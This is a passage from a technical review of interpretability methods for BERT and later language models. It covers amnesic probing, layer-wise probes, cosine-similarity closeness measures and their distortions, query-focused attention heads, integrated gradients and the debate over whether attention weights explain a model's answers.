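Their method trains a linear classifier, with weights $W$, to predict a property from the hidden states. They then apply a projection $P$ that removes the directions the classifier uses, so that $WPh = 0$ for every hidden state $h$. They train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat until no new classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the projected states. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

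| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt prediction. Six is a small sample, and the result concerns BERT's final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than random removal did.

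Deleting a property can also damage other information. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of 768 directions to remove grammatical relations, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting as many random directions reduced it to 12.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of them. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions, about one per class. Without grammatical relations, BERT still predicted 79.5% or 86.8% of words correctly, depending on the method, compared with about 94% after random deletion. So BERT does use this information, though much less than the original figures suggest. They didn't retest phrase boundaries because the data wasn't available.

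Van Aken and colleagues report no test of whether BERT's answers depend on the information about supporting facts in its hidden states. One could remove the directions that mark relevance from the hidden states of a middle layer and see whether BERT still answers "cats". On SQuAD, removing the information that a sentence is a supporting fact could also remove the information that it contains the answer. Separating the two requires a dataset with supporting facts that don't contain the answer, such as "Emily is a wolf" when the answer is "cats".

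### Comparing one layer with another

Van Aken and colleagues also intend the supporting-fact curves to show where in the model the matching happens. They relate their four phases to the steps of older language software. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made a similar comparison in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, where they reported that BERT deals with parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

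Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined that paper and a similar one by Jawahar and others. The differences between layers were often tiny. For example, a verb-tense probe's scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points. They then built a probe that learns which layers and tokens to weight, and ran it with 20 random seeds. It gave more weight to the lower layers for surface properties such as sentence length, but syntactic and semantic properties were almost impossible to tell apart by layer. The layer it weighted most also varied with the sentence and the seed.

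Their criticism doesn't target the supporting-fact probe, whose score on SQuAD and bAbI climbs over many layers. But it is a reason not to read much into the exact layer where the score peaks, especially as van Aken and colleagues report no repeat runs. The ranking of layers can also depend on the measure used. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on parts of speech, but the second was 5.4 points more selective. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also found information spread over more layers than the peak suggests.

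Niu and colleagues still see some value in probing. Their probe for the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree gave most weight to prepositions in low layers (3.2 on average) and to nouns in higher ones (7.3), although its labels contained no parts of speech. They take this as evidence that the probe found linguistic knowledge in BERT rather than merely learning its training data. This is suggestive, but the probe could have picked out common prepositions as individual words.

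### Probes of current language models

The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 probe is *END* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models can tell useful passages from useless ones. The researchers split a long context into chunks and gave the model each chunk separately, followed by the question. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 questions per dataset to predict whether the chunk was useful from the hidden state of the last input token.

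At layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama, the 30% of chunks with the highest scores included between 92% and 100% of the useful ones. In a Llama with 80 layers, the probe stopped improving at about the same layer, between 10 and 15.

Two of their checks address objections to the 2019 probe. When they randomly initialized the models, keeping only the original word vectors, the probe's F1 fell from between 0.86 and 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.71. Always answering "useful" would score 0.67 if useful and useless chunks were equally common in that test, so the probe learned little or nothing by itself. When they left out the question, recall fell to between 0.25 and 0.36, about what picking 30% of the chunks at random would give (0.30). The probe therefore depends on how a chunk relates to the question. It still worked when the question came before the chunk, although recall on one dataset dropped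 from 0.96 to 0.68.

Jin and colleagues also give an example of information that a model fails to use. In their hardest artificial task, which asks for a password among near-identical distractors, Llama 3 answered 7% of questions correctly when given all the chunks. The probe identified the right chunk 99% of the time, and discarding the low-scoring chunks raised accuracy to 68%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe received each chunk alone while the model received them all together. On ordinary questions, discarding chunks improved accuracy only slightly or not at all.

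*Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores individual sentences within the full context, which is closer to van Aken and colleagues' set-up. Its linear probe uses attention weights instead of hidden states. For each of the 336 heads in a small Qwen model, the probe takes the share of attention that a sentence receives from the last position of the prompt. The researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model answered well with the context and badly without it. The labels still marked the sentences containing the answer and HotpotQA's annotated supporting facts, and the researchers shuffled the sentences so that the probe couldn't rely on position.

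They judged the probe by whether a larger model could answer from the sentences it selected. Under a tight length limit, the larger model scored 29.6 when the probe had used the right question and 6.9 when it had used a different question about the same document. The selected sentences were clearly useful for answering the right question, but this doesn't show that the small model would have relied on them for its own answer, since the probe's training labels came from annotators. *SelfElicit* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would have, because the deeper layers of the models it examined attend more to the evidence sentences whether or not the model answers correctly.

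## Measuring closeness, and what distorts it

A probe can pick out the supporting facts even if the question's vectors are nowhere near them, so testing the geometric claim means measuring closeness directly. One way is to pair every question token with every supporting-fact token, average the cosine similarities, and subtract the same average for the rest of the context. Let $Q$ be the question's tokens, $F$ those of the supporting facts and $O$ all other context tokens. For one question at layer $\ell$, the closeness score is

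$$M^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|Q||F|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in F}\cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)},h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{|Q||O|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{k\in O}\cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)},h_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If the geometric claim is right, the average of $M$ over many questions should be above zero in some layers. Van Aken and colleagues don't report such a score. If a question has several supporting facts, each fact needs its own score. For Emily's question, "Wolves are afraid of cats" could make $M$ positive by itself, even if "Emily is a wolf" were no closer to the question than the sentences about mice.

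### Other reasons for a positive score

Shared words such as "afraid" can produce a positive score. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a word's vectors in different sentences are more alike than the vectors of different words, though less so in higher layers. Leaving out pairs of identical tokens helps, but attention may have mixed information from "afraid" into the vectors of neighbouring tokens. A better test compares the supporting fact with irrelevant sentences that share the same words, such as the other three sentences in Emily's context that contain "afraid of".

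Position is another possible cause, as it was for the charts. Shuffling the sentences and averaging over many orders would remove any advantage a sentence gets from being next to the question.

As with the probes, this score also needs to be compared with the same score for BERT before fine-tuning. That model has not been trained to answer questions, so a positive score for it would reflect how BERT represents related text in general.

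bAbI's simple stories allow a test that controls for several of these at once: keep the context and change the name in the question. Jessica is a mouse, so if the question is "What is Jessica afraid of?", the sentence "Wolves are afraid of cats" becomes irrelevant. Its position, its length and the words it shares with the question stay the same. Winona is a wolf, so asking about her leaves the sentence relevant. If the sentence is close to the question for Emily and Winona but not for Jessica, neither position nor shared words can explain the difference.

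### How closely the answer's tokens agree

*Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* reports cosine similarities from question-answering models, but these compare the answer's tokens with each other. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT, on SQuAD 2.0 and on SubjQA, a set of questions about opinions in reviews of things such as books, hotels and electronics. They used only answerable questions. For each question and layer, they ran PCA on the hidden states, kept enough directions to preserve 95% of the variance, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answer tokens. One-word answers like "cats" have no pairs, so they were excluded.

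On the test sets, the average for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong was:

| Layer | SQuAD 2.0 | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034 |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031 |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109 |
| 5 | +0.094 | +0.133 |
| 6 | +0.095 | +0.129 |

The SQuAD gaps are statistically significant only in layers 5 and 6, while on SubjQA the gap is also significant in layer 4. In one SubjQA example, where the model correctly answered "great bathroom", the similarity between the two words rose from 0.29 in layer 3 to 0.62 in layer 4.

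The researchers then trained a small network to predict from these similarities whether an answer was right. On SubjQA it reached a macro-averaged F1 of 69.4, compared with 61.9 for a network using simple cues such as the answer's length and the words it shares with the question. On SQuAD the network using simple cues scored 87.2, while the one using similarities scored 49.2, barely above the 45.7 for always guessing the more common outcome. Combining both kinds of input gave 88.4 on SQuAD and 76.4 on SubjQA.

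The paper also reports a figure of 90.5 for SubjQA as a sign that a better version could catch mistakes almost perfectly. But the inputs to that network depended on whether the answer was right, so the figure is weak evidence that the network can predict mistakes. "Unsupervised" is also a loose description, since the network learned from several hundred answers already marked right or wrong.

One of the "simple cues" is the cosine similarity, in the last layer, between the question's average vector and the predicted answer's. This is close to what a test of matching needs, but the paper gives no separate result for it. It also compares the question only with the answer, not with the supporting facts. In the Emily example, the answer's vector could be close to the question's while the vector for "Emily is a wolf" was far from both.

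High agreement among the answer's tokens fits van Aken and colleagues' fourth phase, answer extraction, better than their third. Once BERT has clearly separated the answer's tokens from the rest, they could easily have similar vectors, wherever the question's vectors are.

The paper's chart, which shows the question in a cluster away from the context, could go with the same closeness score as van Aken and colleagues' charts, even though they look incompatible. The score, $M$, depends only on how much closer the question is to the supporting facts than to the other context sentences. If the question's average similarity is 0.3 with the supporting facts and 0.2 with the other sentences, $M$ is 0.1, even if the question's tokens are so similar to each other that they form a separate cluster.

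### A direction that all the vectors share

If the vectors in a layer were spread evenly across all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of about 0. Ethayarajh found averages well above 0 in almost every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a question word and a fact word with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

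A small example shows what a shared direction does. Let $u$ be a question token, $v$ a token from a supporting fact and $w$ a token from an irrelevant sentence:

$$u=(10,1,0),\qquad v=(10,0,1),\qquad w=(10,-1,0)$$

The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is $100/101 = 0.990$, and that of $u$ and $w$ is $99/101 = 0.980$, so both pairs look almost identical. The first coordinate is the same for all three vectors, so it can't be used to distinguish the tokens. Without it, the cosine similarities are 0 and −1, so $u$ is at right angles to $v$ and points directly away from $w$.

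Ethayarajh corrects for the shared direction by subtracting the average similarity of random words in the same layer. This makes no difference to $M$, because the same number comes off both of its terms and cancels. The shared direction still affects $M$ by shrinking it. Suppose every hidden state is a shared vector $c$ plus an individual part at right angles to it, and the individual parts all have length $r$. Then

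$$M = \frac{r^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+r^2}\,M_{\text{individual}}$$

where $M_{\text{individual}}$ is the score from the individual parts alone. In the example, $r=1$ and $\lVert c\rVert=10$, so a difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.01.

A score of 0.01 could therefore mean strong matching in one layer and almost none in another. The shared direction also changes with depth. In BERT it is much stronger in the second-to-last layer than in the last, so $M$ could dip and recover there even if the matching stayed the same. Subtracting the layer's average vector from every hidden state before computing the similarities fixes this. PCA does the same subtraction, so the 2019 charts don't have this problem.

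### A few dominant dimensions

The shared direction is often due mainly to a few of the 768 numbers in each vector. Cosine similarity sums one term per dimension, $u_k v_k/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, so a few very large terms can determine the total.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of BERT, the average similarity was 0.506, and a single dimension accounted for 88% of it. In Word2Vec, no dimension stood out this way.

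If that dimension had the same value for every token, it would only shift and squeeze the similarities, as in the example above. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted it and recomputed the similarities. The new values explained 99.9% of the variance in the original ones in BERT's input layer, but only 4.6% in layer 11. So in layer 11, one dimension out of 768 largely determined which pairs of tokens looked similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the new values explained 82% of the variance with one dimension deleted and 23% with three deleted.

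A dimension that varies can reverse the order of the similarities. Changing the supporting-fact vector in the example to $(2,1,0)$ gives it a cosine similarity with $u$ of 0.934, lower than the irrelevant token's 0.980, so $M$ is negative. Yet without the first coordinate, the supporting-fact vector points exactly the same way as $u$, and the irrelevant one still points the opposite way. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with straight-line distance, so switching to it does not help.

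This would matter less if the model relied on the same dimensions for its predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Those that dominated cosine similarity were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation. A decisive sentence right after the question could therefore get a high $M$ just because the two are neighbours.

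Standardizing corrects this by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies by the same amount. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity then agreed better with people's judgements of which words are alike, and that the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones. But standardizing gives all dimensions equal weight, which the model may not do. It makes $M$ a fairer measure of the geometry without showing that the model uses that geometry. Attention scores are a different measure of matching because they compare transformed versions of the vectors.

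PCA does not solve the problem of dominant dimensions, because it keeps any dimension with a very large variance. *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* preserved 95% of the variance, which may have kept the dominant dimensions and discarded many small ones that the model uses. A two-dimensional chart discards far more. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, found that 30 principal components captured between 40% and 90% of the variance in six language models, so the first two must capture less. The first two probably capture a larger share in the 2019 charts, because each chart covers only the tokens of a single input. Still, $M$ should be computed from the full vectors, not from chart coordinates.

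### Clusters by sentence and by role

The 2019 chart of layer 7 shows tokens clustering by sentence, and Ethayarajh found a similar pattern in BERT when averaging over 500 sentences. In every layer of BERT, words from the same sentence were more alike than randomly chosen words, but this was not true of GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with and without the dominant dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them, so the contrast between the two models may not be reliable.

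Because tokens cluster by sentence, if one word of "Wolves are afraid of cats" moves close to the question, the other four probably do too. The five words are therefore not independent evidence, and counting token pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is. The sentence is a better unit. For each question, one can rank the context sentences by their average similarity to the question and check whether a supporting fact comes first. In Emily's context, this would happen by chance in 2 cases out of 8, or 25%.

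Tokens can also cluster by their role in the prompt. Lee and Vijayan gave their six models lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a word whose partner the model had to supply. They looked for principal components along which an answer word's coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of its query word and the separator between them. On the best three components, this formula explained at least 80% of the variance in all but one combination of model and task. After they shuffled the answers, it explained at most 2%. Query words, separators and answer words formed separate clusters on those three components.

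This is weak evidence about how the models find the answer. A query word and its answer also sit next to each other in the prompt, so a component that encoded position could produce a good fit, and shuffling the answers would destroy that fit too. Lee and Vijayan showed that the components matter. When they changed the last separator along the three best components, three of the four models they tested gave a different answer at least 96% of the time. An equally large change along the three worst did so at most 25% of the time. But the separator marks where an answer comes next, and disturbing that signal could change the output even if the clusters had no role in choosing the word.

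The tasks involve no reading, but a similar effect could distort $M$. The effect of BERT's question and context markers mostly cancels out, since $M$ compares one part of the context with another. The answer's tokens are a bigger problem, as they were for the probes. On SQuAD they always belong to the supporting fact, so their unusual vectors in the last layers change only that sentence's score. Anyone computing $M$ should therefore report it both with and without the answer's tokens.

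### What cosine similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores length, and BERT's answer scores depend on it. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked at length and angle together. For a token $u$, they fit a straight line that predicts the length of every vector in the input from its cosine similarity to $u$:

$$\lVert h_v\rVert \approx a + b\,\cos(h_u,h_v)$$

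They call $u$ a magnet if the line fits well. If $b$ is positive, vectors that point the same way as $u$ tend to be long, and $u$ is an attracting magnet. If $b$ is negative, these vectors tend to be short, and $u$ is a repelling magnet.

In BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, the answer's tokens stood out as repelling from layer 9 on. Liu and colleagues measure the difference on a scale where −1 means that the answer's tokens were more repelling in every comparison. It was −0.60 in layer 9 and −0.999 in layer 12, and was not significant in layers 1 to 8. In one example, about an injured football player, the tokens of the answer, "torn ACL", were the most strongly repelling in layer 12, while most others in the passage were attracting. In another, the answer was the number 374, and other numbers in the passage were also repelling. Van Aken and colleagues saw something similar in the last layers, where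 other candidates sometimes separate along with the answer.

The regression can't show that these tokens act on the others, as their name suggests. Suppose the answer's vectors are short and point one way, while the rest are long and point elsewhere. For each answer token, the vectors with a high cosine similarity are then the short ones, so the regression line slopes down and the token counts as a repelling magnet, even if it didn't shorten any of them. The result may be another way of describing the answer's separation from the context.

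Liu and colleagues treat the question-answering result as a correlation. They chose not to blank the answer's vectors because the model could hardly mark an answer that had been removed, so its failure would not be evidence about magnets. They instead blanked magnets in a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 69.6% after they blanked the strong attracting magnets in layer 12 and 90.4% after they blanked the same number of random tokens. But they also report that the strong magnets in late layers tended to be the words that express the sentiment, so nearly the same objection applies.

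Another measure that keeps length is covariance, which Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used to study multiple-choice questions in 14 left-to-right models. Eliasof subtracts the prompt's average vector $\bar h$ and multiplies out each pair of tokens:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{D}\,(h_i-\bar h)\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions. The subtraction removes the shared direction, but longer vectors still count for more. The paper averages these values over blocks of the prompt, for instance between the context and each answer option. It compares the context's covariance with the correct option to its covariance with the wrong ones. This is similar to measuring how close a question is to its supporting facts, which the paper does not do.

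In the middle layers, a prompt's vectors vary along only a few directions. From that point to the last layer, the correct option's covariance with the context fell by 0.045 relative to that of the wrong options (95% interval 0.011 to 0.078), across 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. One might expect a relative rise if closeness marked what the model selects. Eliasof cautions that the sign is not evidence for or against an option. The comparison also groups options by whether they were correct, not by whether the model chose them, so it can't show whether covariance follows the model's choices.

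Another of Eliasof's checks covered prompt length, the way words split into tokens, option length and vector length. Together, these explained 62% of the variation in how far the vectors spread out again in late layers, but only 5% of the variation in where the narrowest point fell. If $M$ behaves the same way, the layer where it peaks will be easier to compare across questions than the height of the peak.

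## Attention and gradients: how the model relates question words to the text

Attention compares learned transformations of the hidden states, so its weights can differ from the closeness score $M$. A question word can attend strongly to a token whose vector is far from its own and barely at all to one whose vector is close.

### How a head compares two tokens

Suppose a head compares vectors of $d$ numbers. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

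$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

and the head adds $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}W_V h_j$ to token $i$'s vector. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine which features of the two tokens count in the comparison. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what information moves. In the smaller BERT, $d$ is 64, so a head compares 64 numbers computed from each token's 768.

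Here is an example with two-number vectors, ignoring the scaling by $\sqrt d$. The question token is $(1,0)$, and the context has two tokens, $a=(0.9,0.1)$ and $b=(0,1)$. The question's cosine similarity is 0.99 with $a$ and 0 with $b$, so a closeness measure would match it to $a$. But suppose this head's matrices make it score each token by its second coordinate. Then $a$ scores 0.1 and $b$ scores 1, which gives

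$$\alpha_a=\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1}+e^{1}}\approx 0.29,\qquad \alpha_b=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{0.1}+e^{1}}\approx 0.71$$

If the value matrix leaves the vectors unchanged, the question's new state is

$$(1,0)+0.29\,(0.9,0.1)+0.71\,(0,1)\approx(1.26,\,0.74)$$

Its cosine similarity with $b$ has risen from 0 to 0.51. Token $a$ is still closer, at 0.91, but if three layers in a row added the same mix, $b$ would be closer, at 0.78 compared with 0.71 for $a$.

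Closeness can therefore be a result of attention in an earlier layer. If attention in layer 5 copied the necessary information from "Wolves are afraid of cats" into the question's tokens, their vectors might still lie near that sentence's vectors in layer 8, when the answer no longer depends on their closeness. Moving the vectors apart in layer 8 would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the attention in layer 5 was essential.

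Attention doesn't always bring vectors closer together, however. If the value matrix reversed the sign of every vector, the same attention weights would move the question to $(0.74,-0.74)$, and its cosine similarity with $b$ would be −0.71. So the question's tokens may have attended heavily to "Emily is a wolf" even though it lies away from the question in van Aken and colleagues' chart.

### What a point labelled "cats" contains

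Each round of attention mixes other tokens into a hidden state. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing with gradients, which give the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes slightly. With $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters BERT, they define its share in the hidden state of token $j$ as

$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)}=\frac{\big\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)}/\partial x_i\big\rVert}{\sum_k\big\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)}/\partial x_k\big\rVert}$$

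Researchers ran BERT, without fine-tuning, on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its hidden state after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For 30% of tokens in the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the token's own input.

A dot labelled "cats" on a chart of layer 8 therefore represents much more than that word. The nearest tokens contributed most on average, so the dot probably reflects the rest of its sentence in particular, which fits the clustering by sentence. But distant tokens contributed more in the deeper layers, so the representation of "Emily" in the question could by then include a good deal of information from "wolf".

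Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of input tokens from the last layer's hidden states. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors, then looked for the nearest input token in the same example. A token whose own share is only 10.7% can still stand out this way, because the examples averaged 58 tokens and an equal share would be 1.7%. In addition, the shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as how much information a vector holds.

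### Heads that attend to the relevant passage

Some heads in current language models do relate a question to the facts it needs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, searched for them in left-to-right models that read a long context first and the question afterwards. Their score for head $h$, question $q$ and passage $p$ is the attention that flows from the question's tokens to the passage, averaged over the question:

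$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h(q,p)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in p}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

They computed this for the passages labelled as relevant to 70 questions about long chat histories and kept the heads with the highest averages. They used 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, or about 1–2% of all heads by their estimate.

To find the relevant passages for a new question, they average the selected heads' scores for each passage and subtract the score the passage gets when the question is just "N/A". This control, which the 2019 charts lack, is useful because it removes attention that a passage would get regardless of the question, for instance because of its position.

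The choice of heads makes a large difference. On further questions from the same benchmark, LongMemEval, these percentages of the relevant passages were among the top-ranked ones:

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The copying heads were identified with an older method, which looks for heads that attend most to a word in the text when the model writes the same word. For Emily's question, such a head would attend to "cats" when the model writes "cats". This method would miss attention to "Emily is a wolf", which the query-focused score could in principle detect.

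Zhang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B almost completely failed to find a sentence planted in a long irrelevant text when they disabled its top 32 query-focused heads. Disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less harm, and only eight heads were in both groups. The model evidently needs the query-focused heads for this task. But disabling a head removes everything it does for every passage, so the test doesn't show whether a particular answer depended on the passage that received the most attention. They also selected and scored the heads using labelled passages, a kind of evidence that Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out as a test of faithfulness.

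The paper's own results give reason for doubt. On a benchmark of claims about books, the top five passages included 94.6% of the relevant ones for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 98.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the models judged the claims from those passages, their accuracy was 24.4% and 74.1%, respectively. The small model's heads attended to nearly all the relevant passages, yet the model usually misjudged the claims.

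*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap within a single model. Its task lists the links of a network and asks for the path between two points, so the model only has to look up the next link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right link in the top 5%, but the attention it received dropped sharply, which a ranking of sentences by attention would not show.

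To fix this, they select the tokens that these heads attend to most and add $\log\beta$ to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies $e^{s_{ij}}$ by $\beta$. In the worked example, $\beta=2$ for token $b$ would raise its weight from 0.71 to 0.83. This improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% (relative). So attention to these tokens affects the output, and the unmodified model gave them too little.

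Researchers can also train the heads to rank passages better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model so that 16 such heads would attend most to the labelled passages. The share of relevant passages in the top five rose from 94.8% to 96.9% on HotpotQA and from 71.2% to 77.4% on MuSiQue, another dataset of questions that need several facts. The larger gain on MuSiQue is unsurprising because its labels were part of the training data. This training makes the heads more useful for search, but it also makes their attention harder to interpret as an explanation of answers, since they would highlight the annotated facts whether or not the model needed them.

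### Which words matter at each layer

Attention weights show where information comes from, whereas gradients of the answer's probability measure what the answer is sensitive to. Ordinary gradients can understate a vector's importance when the model is already almost certain of an answer such as "cats", because a slight change to any vector then hardly changes the probability, even if removing that vector would change the answer. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

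Ramnath and colleagues applied this separately to each layer of a 12-layer BERT. They treat the hidden states at layer $\ell$ as the input and everything above as the model. For passage word $i$ with vector $h_i$, the score is approximately

$$I_i=\Big\lVert\, h_i\odot\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_i}\Big|_{\frac{k}{50}h}\Big\rVert$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted answer and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The blank input is a vector of zeros. They then looked at which kinds of word were among the five with the highest scores. "Question words" here means words of the question that also occur in the passage, and "nearby words" are those within five places of the answer. The percentages for some of the layers are:

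| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: nearby words | DuoRC: question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 6.0 |

DuoRC, another reading dataset, has passages of about 500 words. On both SQuAD and DuoRC, the question words become less important in deeper layers and the answer becomes more important, though on SQuAD the question words recover at layer 8. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers relate the question to the passage and the later layers strengthen the answer. They don't report what share of all passage words each category makes up, so the change across layers is more informative than any single figure.

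On "how many" and "how much" questions, the later layers gave more importance to other numbers in the passage. On SQuAD, the share of the passage's numbers that ranked among the five most important words rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 15.5% at layer 11, although the model got 87% of these questions exactly right. Ramnath and colleagues call this focusing on confusing words and find it puzzling. But their score uses the length of a vector, so it doesn't show whether a word makes an answer more or less likely. A rival number could score highly because its vector makes the model less likely to pick it, and a model choosing between "four" and "eight" would have to respond to both.

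These results suggest that BERT relates the question to the passage in its early layers. This seems to conflict with the probing results, since probes detected supporting facts best in the high layers.

Much of the conflict arises because the two methods measure different things. The probe tests whether a sentence's hidden states contain a sign of relevance, while integrated gradients test how much the answer would change if those states changed. BERT could use "Wolves are afraid of cats" in layer 4 and still carry a sign of its relevance to layer 11, where a probe would find it. Token mixing also affects the gradients. Once attention has moved a fact into the answer's hidden state, the attribution shifts to the answer's position and away from the fact's own.

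The two studies also group the text differently. On SQuAD, the probe treats the answer as part of the supporting sentence, whereas Ramnath and colleagues count individual words and put the answer in its own category. If a late layer gives high importance to the answer token, their table shows a shift away from question words, while a sentence-level count would show that the supporting fact still matters.

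Neither method measures question-fact matching directly. Ramnath and colleagues score only the words of the passage, so their scores don't measure the importance of the question's own hidden states at any layer. A word such as "afraid" in the passage could matter for the answer even if its hidden state isn't close to that of the question's "afraid". It would be informative to run both methods on the same bAbI model and add up the gradient scores by sentence. If "Emily is a wolf" became less important in the middle layers while the probe still detected it, that would support the idea that the model had already used the fact. If the sentence was never important, the probe would be detecting something that the answer didn't depend on.

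### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain answers when van Aken and colleagues proposed using closeness. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models built on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. A single attention layer on top of the LSTM assigns weights to the words' hidden states before the model makes a prediction. The tasks included text classification, three bAbI tasks, and questions about CNN news articles.

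They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared each word's attention weight with the gradient and with the change in the output when they removed the word. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, came out low, especially for question answering:

| Task | Attention vs. gradients | Attention vs. removal | Attention vs. gradients, simpler model |
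|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The simpler model replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Attention agrees with gradients much better there, which suggests that the disagreement in the LSTM comes from mixing information between words. The LSTM's vector at "wolf" can contain information from any other word, so a high weight on it needn't mean that "wolf" was important. BERT also mixes information between tokens. However, the LSTM was only 48% accurate on the two-fact task and 62% on the three-fact task, so those rows describe models that often failed to find the answer.

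Jain and Wallace also asked whether different attention would have led to a different prediction. When they shuffled the attention weights, the output often hardly changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within a small tolerance. For one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. They argue that showing a reader either set of weights would be misleading.

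Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures but not their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace replaced them by hand, separately for each example, so an actual model might never produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also considered it enough for attention to provide one of several possible explanations.

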